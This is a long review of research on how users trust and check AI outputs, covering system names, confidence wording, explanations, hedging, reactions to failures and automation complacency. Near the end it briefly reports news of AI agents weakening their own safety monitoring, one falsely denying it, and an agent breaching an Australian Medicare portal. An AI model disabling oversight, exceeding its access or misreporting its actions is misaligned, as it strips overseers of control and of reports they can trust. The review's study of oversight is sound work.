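In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do while using five driver-assistance systems. The drivers heard the systems' names but not which companies made them. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other four. One of those four was Super Cruise, a General Motors system that, unlike Autopilot, allowed hands-free driving on certain highways. People had gotten the wrong idea from the names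 about which system needed more supervision. Some even thought it would be safe to take a nap, 6 percent with Autopilot and 3 percent with the other systems.

The survey isolates the effect of a name fairly well because respondents knew little more than the names. But most of them had never used the system they were asked about, whereas owners also have manuals, warnings and experience to go by. In 2022 the same institute surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. It found that 53 percent of Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users felt comfortable treating their car as self-driving.

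The name was probably not the main cause, because Autopilot would then have come first and ProPILOT would not have been so far behind. But the systems and their buyers also differ. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which could itself make the car feel self-driving. The institute's two surveys suggest that a name shapes first impressions and that the system's behavior matters more once people use it. That would fit the experiments in which people went by the accuracy they observed instead of the accuracy they were told. Neither survey measured how closely people watched the road.

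California's Department of Motor Vehicles began a case against Tesla in 2022 over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the company's use of "Autopilot" was misleading. It ordered a 30-day suspension of Tesla's license to sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to comply first. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and that the suspension would not go ahead. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system. Researchers could treat the change of names as a natural experiment and compare how attentive new owners are before and after it.

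### Does publicity reduce checking?

No study appears to have tracked whether published benchmark scores change how much people check a system in real work. The claim that benchmark publicity makes users less careful is an inference from experiments in which high stated accuracy increased reliance, and it assumes that people who rely on a system more also check it less.

Each step could fail. Many users may never see a benchmark score, or may see so many that they ignore them all. Those who see one may soon rely on their own impressions instead, as participants did in the experiments. A company may also choose a model for its high score without telling its employees, so the score would not affect how carefully they check. To test the claim directly, researchers could give groups of workers the same model, show each group a different genuine published score, and count the planted errors each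 group finds.

Publishing a score can also make people more careful. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, people relied mostly on the stated figure rather than on how often the model agreed with them, which was misleading. In the checking model used earlier, a published figure that raised the overconfident user's estimate of the failure rate from 1 percent to the true 4 percent would reduce uncaught failures by 60 percent.

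A score does this only if it describes the user's own kind of task and people act on it when it is lower than they expected. The participants who heard "60 percent" did not act on it. Guess rates are promising because they concern the failures that users are least likely to notice. Someone choosing between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 learns almost nothing about these failures from the models' overall scores. From each model's accuracy and guess rate, they could work out that Opus 5.5 answers more of the hard factual questions correctly, but that its answers to them need about three times as many corrections.

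## Why fluent answers seem reliable

A guess rate describes a model's answers in general. A reader still has to decide whether a particular answer is right, and often knows too little about the subject to judge its content. They can look the answer up, which takes time, or go by how it is written, including how easily it reads, how long it is, how confident it sounds, and whether it gives reasons and cites sources.

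These cues are some evidence of knowledge when the writer is a person. Someone who explains a tax rule clearly and names the relevant statute has usually studied it, because it is hard to do both without knowing the subject. People also generalize from one sign of knowledge to others. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is finicky about correcting grammar. You might expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too. The researchers it describes argue that people form beliefs about language models in the same way.

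Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easily people take in information. A sentence can be easy to take in because its words are simple, its print is clear or the reader has seen it before. People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, even if the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as how strongly the print contrasts with the page. The main experiments on AI answers vary length, wording and supporting material, so they test related cues rather than ease of reading itself.

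A language model can produce all of these cues whether or not its answer is right. False outputs are often indistinguishable from correct ones in tone and fluency, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that a model writes its explanation after committing to an answer, so it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer.

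Answers also refer to authorities much more often than they link to them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined two large collections of real conversations with AI models. Among 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a user reply, 31.9 percent contained phrases citing research, reports, experts or another authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written-out web address. A small audit suggested that about a third of the detected phrases were false positives, which would lower the first figure to about 21 percent. The saved conversations may also lack some links that users saw.

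### A model's confidence and its users' confidence

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can sometimes read these probabilities, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers and his colleagues compared the probability a model gave its chosen answer with users' estimates of how likely it was to be right. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from ten academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

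In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its default explanation. They then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers scored these estimates in two ways. For calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidenceₘ − share correctₘ|

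where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1.

Someone who gives every answer a 60 percent chance of being right, when 60 percent of them are, has no calibration error but cannot discriminate between right and wrong answers. Discrimination is especially useful for oversight because people can use it to decide which answers to check.

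| Model | Error: model | Error: users, default wording | Error: users, matched wording | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: users, default wording | Discrimination: users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

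With default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Users also overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not judge the answers noticeably better than other users did.

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted a wide range of model confidence, which made the trivia set unusually hard. GPT-4o got 63 percent of it right, compared with 85 percent of a larger sample. Participants who expected its usual performance would have been overconfident even if its style had not misled them. The harder questions do not explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that score compares answers within the same set.

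A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and came in one of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones had a median of 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

Longer explanations made people more confident in answers but didn't help them spot mistakes. Discrimination between correct and incorrect answers averaged 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version. Longer explanations also gave more reasons, which may account for some of their effect on confidence. But Steyvers and colleagues cite research on peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when the information was the same.

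The statements of confidence also had a strong effect, which suggested that models could help users by matching their wording to their internal confidence. The researchers simulated this without new participants, by keeping only the judgments from the second experiment where the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65 percent or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75 percent and "sure" above that.

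As the table shows, matched wording reduced calibration error and improved discrimination for all three models. The researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same data, so the figures are probably too favorable. But averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, both still better than with default explanations.

Matched wording did not help people choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82 percent of these agreed with the model's. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. They could tell an answer was doubtful but did not know the correct one. Outside the experiment, people who doubt an answer can often look it up, so an accurate warning may be more useful.

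### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues measured both whether people went along with an answer and how confident they were. They registered their analysis in advance, which left them less room to pick favorable results. Each of 308 participants answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants never learned which answers were right, or that Theta was wrong half the time.

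The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone increased agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by 5 when it was wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and, if anything, increased agreement with right ones. When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. The overall percentages may therefore not apply to easier questions.

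Whether a model that shows its sources should also explain its answers depends on how reliable the model is. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a model that was right 95 percent of the time, users who saw both sources and explanations would be right 77 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for users who saw only sources. But they would reject only 23 percent of the model's wrong answers, compared with 32 percent. A persuasive explanation can therefore make users more accurate overall but less likely to catch the model's errors.

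Some explanations contradicted their answers. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, which occurred for only three of the 12 questions, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Even so, most people accepted a wrong answer that they could have rejected by reading the explanation closely.

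All the sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so fabricated or irrelevant links might reassure people without helping them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. *Trust Me on This* (2026) compared pairs of answers generated from retrieved documents and found that people's trust did not always match the answers' objective quality.

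### When a model expresses doubt

People respond strongly to small changes in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people would rely on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". The trivia task was simulated and used no real model outputs, so participants had little to go on except the phrase. Who seems to be in doubt may also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more effectively than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

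Expressing more doubt may also lead people to reject correct answers. In one condition of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI system hedged when a measure of its own uncertainty was high. About 69 percent of the hedges were on wrong responses. When the system hedged on a correct response, acceptance fell from 87 to 49 percent. When it hedged on a wrong one, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent, which could be due to chance. Across all correct responses, hedged or not, acceptance fell by 18 percentage points, which was also not statistically significant. When the researchers placed hedges only on responses they knew to be wrong, people accepted correct ones about as often as before.

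Users who discard hedged answers instead of checking them lose the correct ones along with the wrong ones. Checking would let them keep the correct answers and lose only the time it takes.

Hedges also help only if models use them on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged on 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40 percent. These figures imply that about 17 percent of all answers were hedged. A user who checked only those answers could catch at most a quarter of the wrong ones. Checking the same number at random would catch at most 17 percent, so relying on the hedges was only slightly better than checking at random.

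When a question left out information the models needed, they hedged on 27 percent of their wrong answers, only slightly more than the 22 percent for fully specified questions. Only 6 percent of the answers they attempted to these incomplete questions began by pointing out the missing context or stating an assumption about it.

It is unclear whether newer models express uncertainty better. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes 2025 research that found models favored decisive answers and hedged little, though additional training made one method's hedges better match the model's uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* appeared in November 2026, so the problem still existed then.

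Guess rates vary widely among recent models, and they do not measure how a model words the answers it gives. A model that rarely guesses could still sound equally sure of its right and wrong answers.

### From confidence to checking

Most of this evidence concerns how confident people are in an answer or whether they agree with it. Neither shows how much they check the answer. For example, a person may agree with an answer after checking it thoroughly.

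Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with CoSLR, an AI tool for reviewing research literature. The tool writes fluent reports with citations and requires a person to confirm its work at several points. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Of the 63, 22 chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Those who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust it more.

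Islam and colleagues stress that these answers reflect attitudes and do not show that anyone would skip a check. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond those the tool requires. The researchers did not measure the quality of the summaries, so the trust may have been justified. They also did not compare the summaries with a less polished version. About 70 percent of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene manually, which means many were still interested in oversight.

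Records of real conversations give more direct evidence of behavior. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January. About 12 percent produced an artifact such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In those conversations, users gave more detailed instructions than in the others, but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Users may have thought checking was unnecessary because the artifacts looked finished. But they may also have tested the code or read the document outside the conversation, and factual accuracy matters less for some artifacts, such as the design of an app.

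Biswas and Lin found that users replied by asking for support or disputing the answer in 28.7 percent of the exchanges. After a hedged answer, users were 10 percent more likely to ask for support and 4 percent more likely to dispute the answer, relative to carrying on. If hedging causes this difference, its effect on visible checking is far smaller than its effect on reliance in the trivia experiment. However, the conversations do not show whether users opened a link or searched the web.

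Kim and her co-authors recorded clicks on sources. Of their 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where Theta provided them. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the answer right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People seemed slightly less likely to click when Theta gave an explanation, but the effect was not statistically significant. In a smaller study, where 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the click rate was 64 percent, perhaps because being observed made them more diligent.

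Villavicencio and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that checking can change without a matching change in confidence. They gave 192 people medical questions with fixed AI answers, half of them wrong, and recorded link clicks and web searches. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or colored highlighting of uncertain words.

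Participants who saw scores for each step opened links in 32 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent in the group that saw no scores. They also searched the web less, at a rate of 25 percent rather than 34. Yet their confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly, and they agreed with the AI about as often. One of them explained not checking by writing "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement from 67 to 73 percent without significantly reducing checks.

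The scores for each step appeared in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer. The diagram itself, rather than the uncertainty it displayed, may have made the answer seem already checked. Either way, measuring people's confidence with a survey would not have revealed the drop in checking.

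## What users do after a visible failure

People's responses to visible failures seem hard to reconcile. In some experiments, people refused to rely on a statistical model after seeing its mistakes, even though it was more accurate than they were. In a recent study, programmers working with an AI agent may have gone back to light checking after a single correct result.

Part of the explanation is that these studies measured different things. After a failure, people can use a system less, or keep using it and check it more carefully.

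### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people lose confidence in a statistical model more quickly than in a person. In their first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used real application data to predict how well past students had done. A model made predictions from the same data. First, some participants made 15 practice forecasts, some saw 15 of the model's, some did both and some did neither. Those who saw forecasts also learned the students' true results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

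People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. The model was more accurate in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the student task, and 90 to 97 percent larger in the task of ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves.

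The airline experiment had 410 participants. Dietvorst and his co-authors repeated it with 1,036 because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and they found the same effect. Confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.75 among people who had seen no forecasts and 3.34 among those who had seen the model's. The two groups' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.92 and 2.83, respectively.

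Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, and in the student task the model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so this result does not show that people drop a system after one error. Participants also had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, so they could not follow it and correct the ones that looked wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone who uses an AI model to write text or code can nearly always change the result, so they have less reason to abandon the model after a mistake.

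People do not start out averse to algorithms, either. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and noted that people already rely widely on algorithms to choose films, flights and investments. The airline experiment fits this, since people who had seen no forecasts trusted the model more than themselves.

Trust can also fall further than use does. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice. In the only one that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's reliance on the advice fell less than their stated trust. A survey taken after a failure may therefore exaggerate how much people's behavior has changed.

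### Mistakes that a person would not make

Some errors reduce trust more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people expect tasks that are easy or hard for humans to be easy or hard for AI too, so they see failure on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence, as they would in a person. This inference can be wrong for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice math problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the people they tested. ChatGPT did no better on the problems that people found easy than on those they found hard.

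Another 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve particular problems. They expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for humans, and they lost more confidence after learning that it had failed an easy problem than a hard one.

The same thing happened with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. About 900 current or expecting parents read real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. The answers were equally useless, but some of the misunderstandings were more natural than others. For example, a person asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, but few people would name a brand of baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 percent then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who saw the more natural ones. Since parents rated a large majority of the chatbot's answers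 as highly useful, many of those who turned it down were probably rejecting a good source of advice.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 judgments about how one answer from a language model changed people's expectations of another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change expectations about the second. The researchers then trained software to predict when expectations would change, and it predicted a change in 46 percent of cases after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about color would make people doubt the model's answer to a complex chemistry question, while a right answer would make little difference.

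The same reasoning can make people trust a system too much. Vafa and his co-authors give the example of Llama-2, an older model that answered an economics question correctly. This made people more confident that it would get basic arithmetic right, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

In a newer experiment, errors on easy tasks did not reduce people's willingness to pay for an AI tool significantly more than errors on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, each of which would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and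 21 after five.

Judging by the bids, people reacted only weakly to the number of failures. Someone who cared only about the expected payment would bid 50 cents times their estimated chance of success. Bids of 27 and 21 cents imply estimates of 54 and 42 percent, although the tool had succeeded 90 and 50 percent of the time in the demonstration. The observed success rates differed by 40 percentage points, but the implied estimates differed by only 12. These estimates are rough because participants also had to write their own prompts and may have been wary of losing money. No group saw an error-free tool, so the experiment does not measure how much the first error matters.

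### How soon people relax again

The timing of an error also affects trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch an AI classifier label 14 images, as if screening for military threats or for content harmful to children. For most participants, the classifier raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

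Trust was lowest, averaging 2.72, when the last image brought a severe false alarm, compared with 3.35 when it brought a minor one. In the military version, a severe error at the end reduced trust by 0.85 points compared with no errors, but the social media version showed no significant drop. Some people who saw the classifier get the first image wrong wrote that they changed their minds as it got the rest right. Early errors may therefore do less lasting damage because people have time to see the system succeed again. However, when the researchers excluded people who had seen no errors, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer statistically significant.

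In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured checking as well as trust. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent edited the code directly, and participants could read, change or run it, or ask the agent about it. Their code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand in each task, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

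The researchers controlled what the agent produced in each of six tasks. In two tasks, its code was correct. In two others, the code had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. In the last two, the defect was visible because the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw their results, and then did another of each kind in the same order.

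Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study recorded an outcome, although in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required checks, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to look it over. These extra checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participants did not realize what the evidence meant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Running the supplied example again might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

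Most people did not suspect that anything was wrong. They handed in 34 of the 43 unfixed defects with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

Seeing a visible failure made little difference overall. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible one in the same round, and 40 percent of those after it. The comparison is imperfect because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

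The order of the tasks seemed to matter more. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and her co-authors suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that a single success may undo this.

The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and there are good reasons for caution. The 11 cases came from only six people. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with participants fixing the silent defect in 8 percent of cases in the hardest task and 75 percent in the easiest. The difference between the groups remained significant after adjusting for difficulty, but only two tasks appeared in both groups. For the six people, the silent defect was also always in the last task of the round, when they may have been more tired.

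The drop is also suspiciously large. If people had only stopped being extra careful, they should have gone back to fixing about 39 percent of silent defects, as they did before the visible failure. A fall to 9 percent needs another explanation, such as harder tasks or chance. The improvement right after a visible failure, from 39 to 50 percent, is much smaller than the drop.

Participants did better after they saw their results for the first three tasks. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks tended to be better targeted, and they recognized the defect in 54 percent of cases, up from 31 percent. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, said that failing one suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain the improvement, because nobody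 did the second round without seeing their results first.

Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second, even though participants fixed many more of the defects.

Unlike the forecasters in *Algorithm Aversion*, these programmers had to use the agent, so they could not abandon it when it failed. Another difference is that the forecasters could not check individual predictions. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. People may abandon a system after it fails if they have an easy alternative, and otherwise keep using it with only a little more care.

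### Failures in the news

Many people hear about serious AI failures in the news before they experience one. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on how the public reacts when AI used by governments fails. People generalized from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than from one person's failure to other people. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more similar to one another than humans are.

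If the same is true of AI assistants, news about one company's model would make people warier of another's. That wariness would help where the models share a weakness but mislead people where they differ, as they do in how often they guess. The studies also concerned what people infer from a failure, and those inferences may not change how much people check.

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. The story made headlines around the world, but courts have kept finding invented citations. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed hundreds of such cases, many involving people who represented themselves.

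These numbers show that publicity did not solve the problem, but it may still have had some effect. The use of AI in legal work has grown since 2023, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases. If ten times as many filings relied on AI and each had a fifth as many errors on average, total errors would still double. To measure the effect of publicity, researchers would need to know how many filings used AI and how carefully people checked them.

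The most prominent incidents of 2026 involved AI agents. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the breach happened in June but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

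No one seems to have published measurements of how these disclosures changed people's trust in AI agents, how much they use them or how closely they supervise them. The delay is itself a problem because, for about three months, people deciding how much freedom to give an agent could not take the Medicare breach into account.

### Learning about the wrong kind of error

Failures tend to make news because they are striking. A made-up court case is more newsworthy than a real one that an AI model has slightly misdescribed. Striking failures are also often easy to recognize once someone looks, so the checks people learn from them may not catch less obvious errors. A lawyer who now confirms that every cited case exists will catch the invented ones, but can still miss a real case that does not support the sentence citing it. The legal research tools tested by Magesh and colleagues made this kind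 of error.

The programming study contains a similar mismatch. Its visible defects included functions that returned nothing or an empty list. Its silent defects were subtler, such as code that merged two back-to-back classes in a timetable that should have stayed separate. A programmer who learns from a visible defect to check that code returns something will not find the merged classes with that check. The results after the first round may have been more useful because people learned from them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

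People seem to aim their checks at the kinds of error they know about. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students, and found that their doubts tended to concern particular kinds of failure, such as mathematical errors. When asked what they always verify, 68 percent named factual content, 52 percent numbers and 37 percent creative ideas. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how much they check. Targeted checking makes sense if the errors people know about are also the most harmful. Otherwise, people can spend a lot of effort on checking and still catch only a small share of the errors.

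Developers have good reason to fix visible failures first, but doing so could increase the number of failures that users miss. Suppose a model fails in 5 percent of uses, a tenth of its failures are visible, and its user catches half of the silent ones. Uncaught failures then occur in 2.25 percent of uses. If the developer eliminates the visible failures, the failure rate drops to 4.5 percent. But suppose the user, who no longer sees anything go wrong, relaxes and catches only a fifth of the silent failures. Uncaught failures then rise to 3.6 percent of uses. The size of this effect depends on how much the user relaxes, which no study has measured for a change of this kind.

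Some publicized failures hold a lesson that also applies to silent errors. ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. That denial, like the lawyer's exchange with ChatGPT in 2023, is a reason not to rely on a system's own account of its work. Yet several participants in *Looks Fine to Me* asked the coding agent to check its own code or write the tests for it. This can help, but only if the user knows what the tests cover and can interpret the results.

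## How closely checking follows perceived reliability

To show that people check less because a system seems reliable, researchers have to count the failures people miss and rule out other causes, such as tiredness or a heavy workload. In the early 1990s, psychologists counted missed failures in simulated cockpits, where they knew when each failure would happen.

### Monitoring automation in a simulated cockpit

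In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks at once on a computer. They steered a target with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks by hand, and watched four meters for faults, which an automatic system usually detected and fixed. When the system missed a fault, participants had ten seconds to press a key. The experimenters told them that the system was not completely reliable and needed supervision, but that they should focus on the other two tasks.

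Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group, the automation caught the same number in every block, 14 for some participants and 9 for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9. The automation stopped working in the last two of the twelve blocks.

People using automation whose reliability varied were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. People using automation with constant reliability caught far fewer, and the difference was significant in every block but the first. The constant-reliability group improved when the automation stopped working, but still did worse than the other group. Parasuraman and his co-authors called this complacency. They had predicted that people using a consistent system would form an opinion of it early and stop watching closely.

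One result does not fit easily with the idea that people watch a system less when it seems more reliable. Among people with constant automation, it made no significant difference whether the system missed two faults in every block or seven. But a green "OK" light stayed on when the system missed a fault, so people who overlooked the misses may not have known how unreliable it was. The researchers did not measure what participants believed, and an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference. In a 1993 experiment by May and colleagues, people did detect more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

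*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. When participants had several tasks, those whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

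Real cockpit automation fails much less often than the systems in these experiments. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested more realistic reliability in two studies. Participants again flew by hand while monitoring aircraft displays, and the studies also tested whether they would notice a single failure in three sessions. As reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Monitoring also declined with experience and was poorer when the displays were harder to monitor. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to describe the same studies and adds that people who reported more trust monitored less well overall.

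These studies are some of the best evidence for the link because they measured both trust and detection. However, a more reliable system also has fewer failures to find. Trust may rise because failures are rare, while detection may fall because rare failures are hard to spot, even for someone who is trying. Psychologists have studied this second effect in tasks that involve no automation.

### Targets that people miss because they are rare

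In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search mock baggage images for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare as very robust.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an even larger difference in a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, though the rarest items may also have been less familiar. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers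 are less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare.

Part of the effect may occur because people who expect few targets have reason to decide sooner that an image contains none, just as a user who expects few failures has reason to stop checking sooner. But people also get used to pressing the "no" key and sometimes press it too quickly. They can catch some of these mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last response. A person who has approved a hundred commands in a row could make the same kind of slip without forming any belief about the next one.

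Attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity in most of the analyses. The researchers concluded that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

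There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. First, rare targets were clearly associated with more mind wandering only in displays that contained a target. Spotting the T may have made people more likely to report that they had been paying attention. Second, people answered "absent" faster when targets were rare, whereas mind wandering made those answers slower. Something else probably made them hurry, such as expecting to find nothing.

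### Drivers over a month

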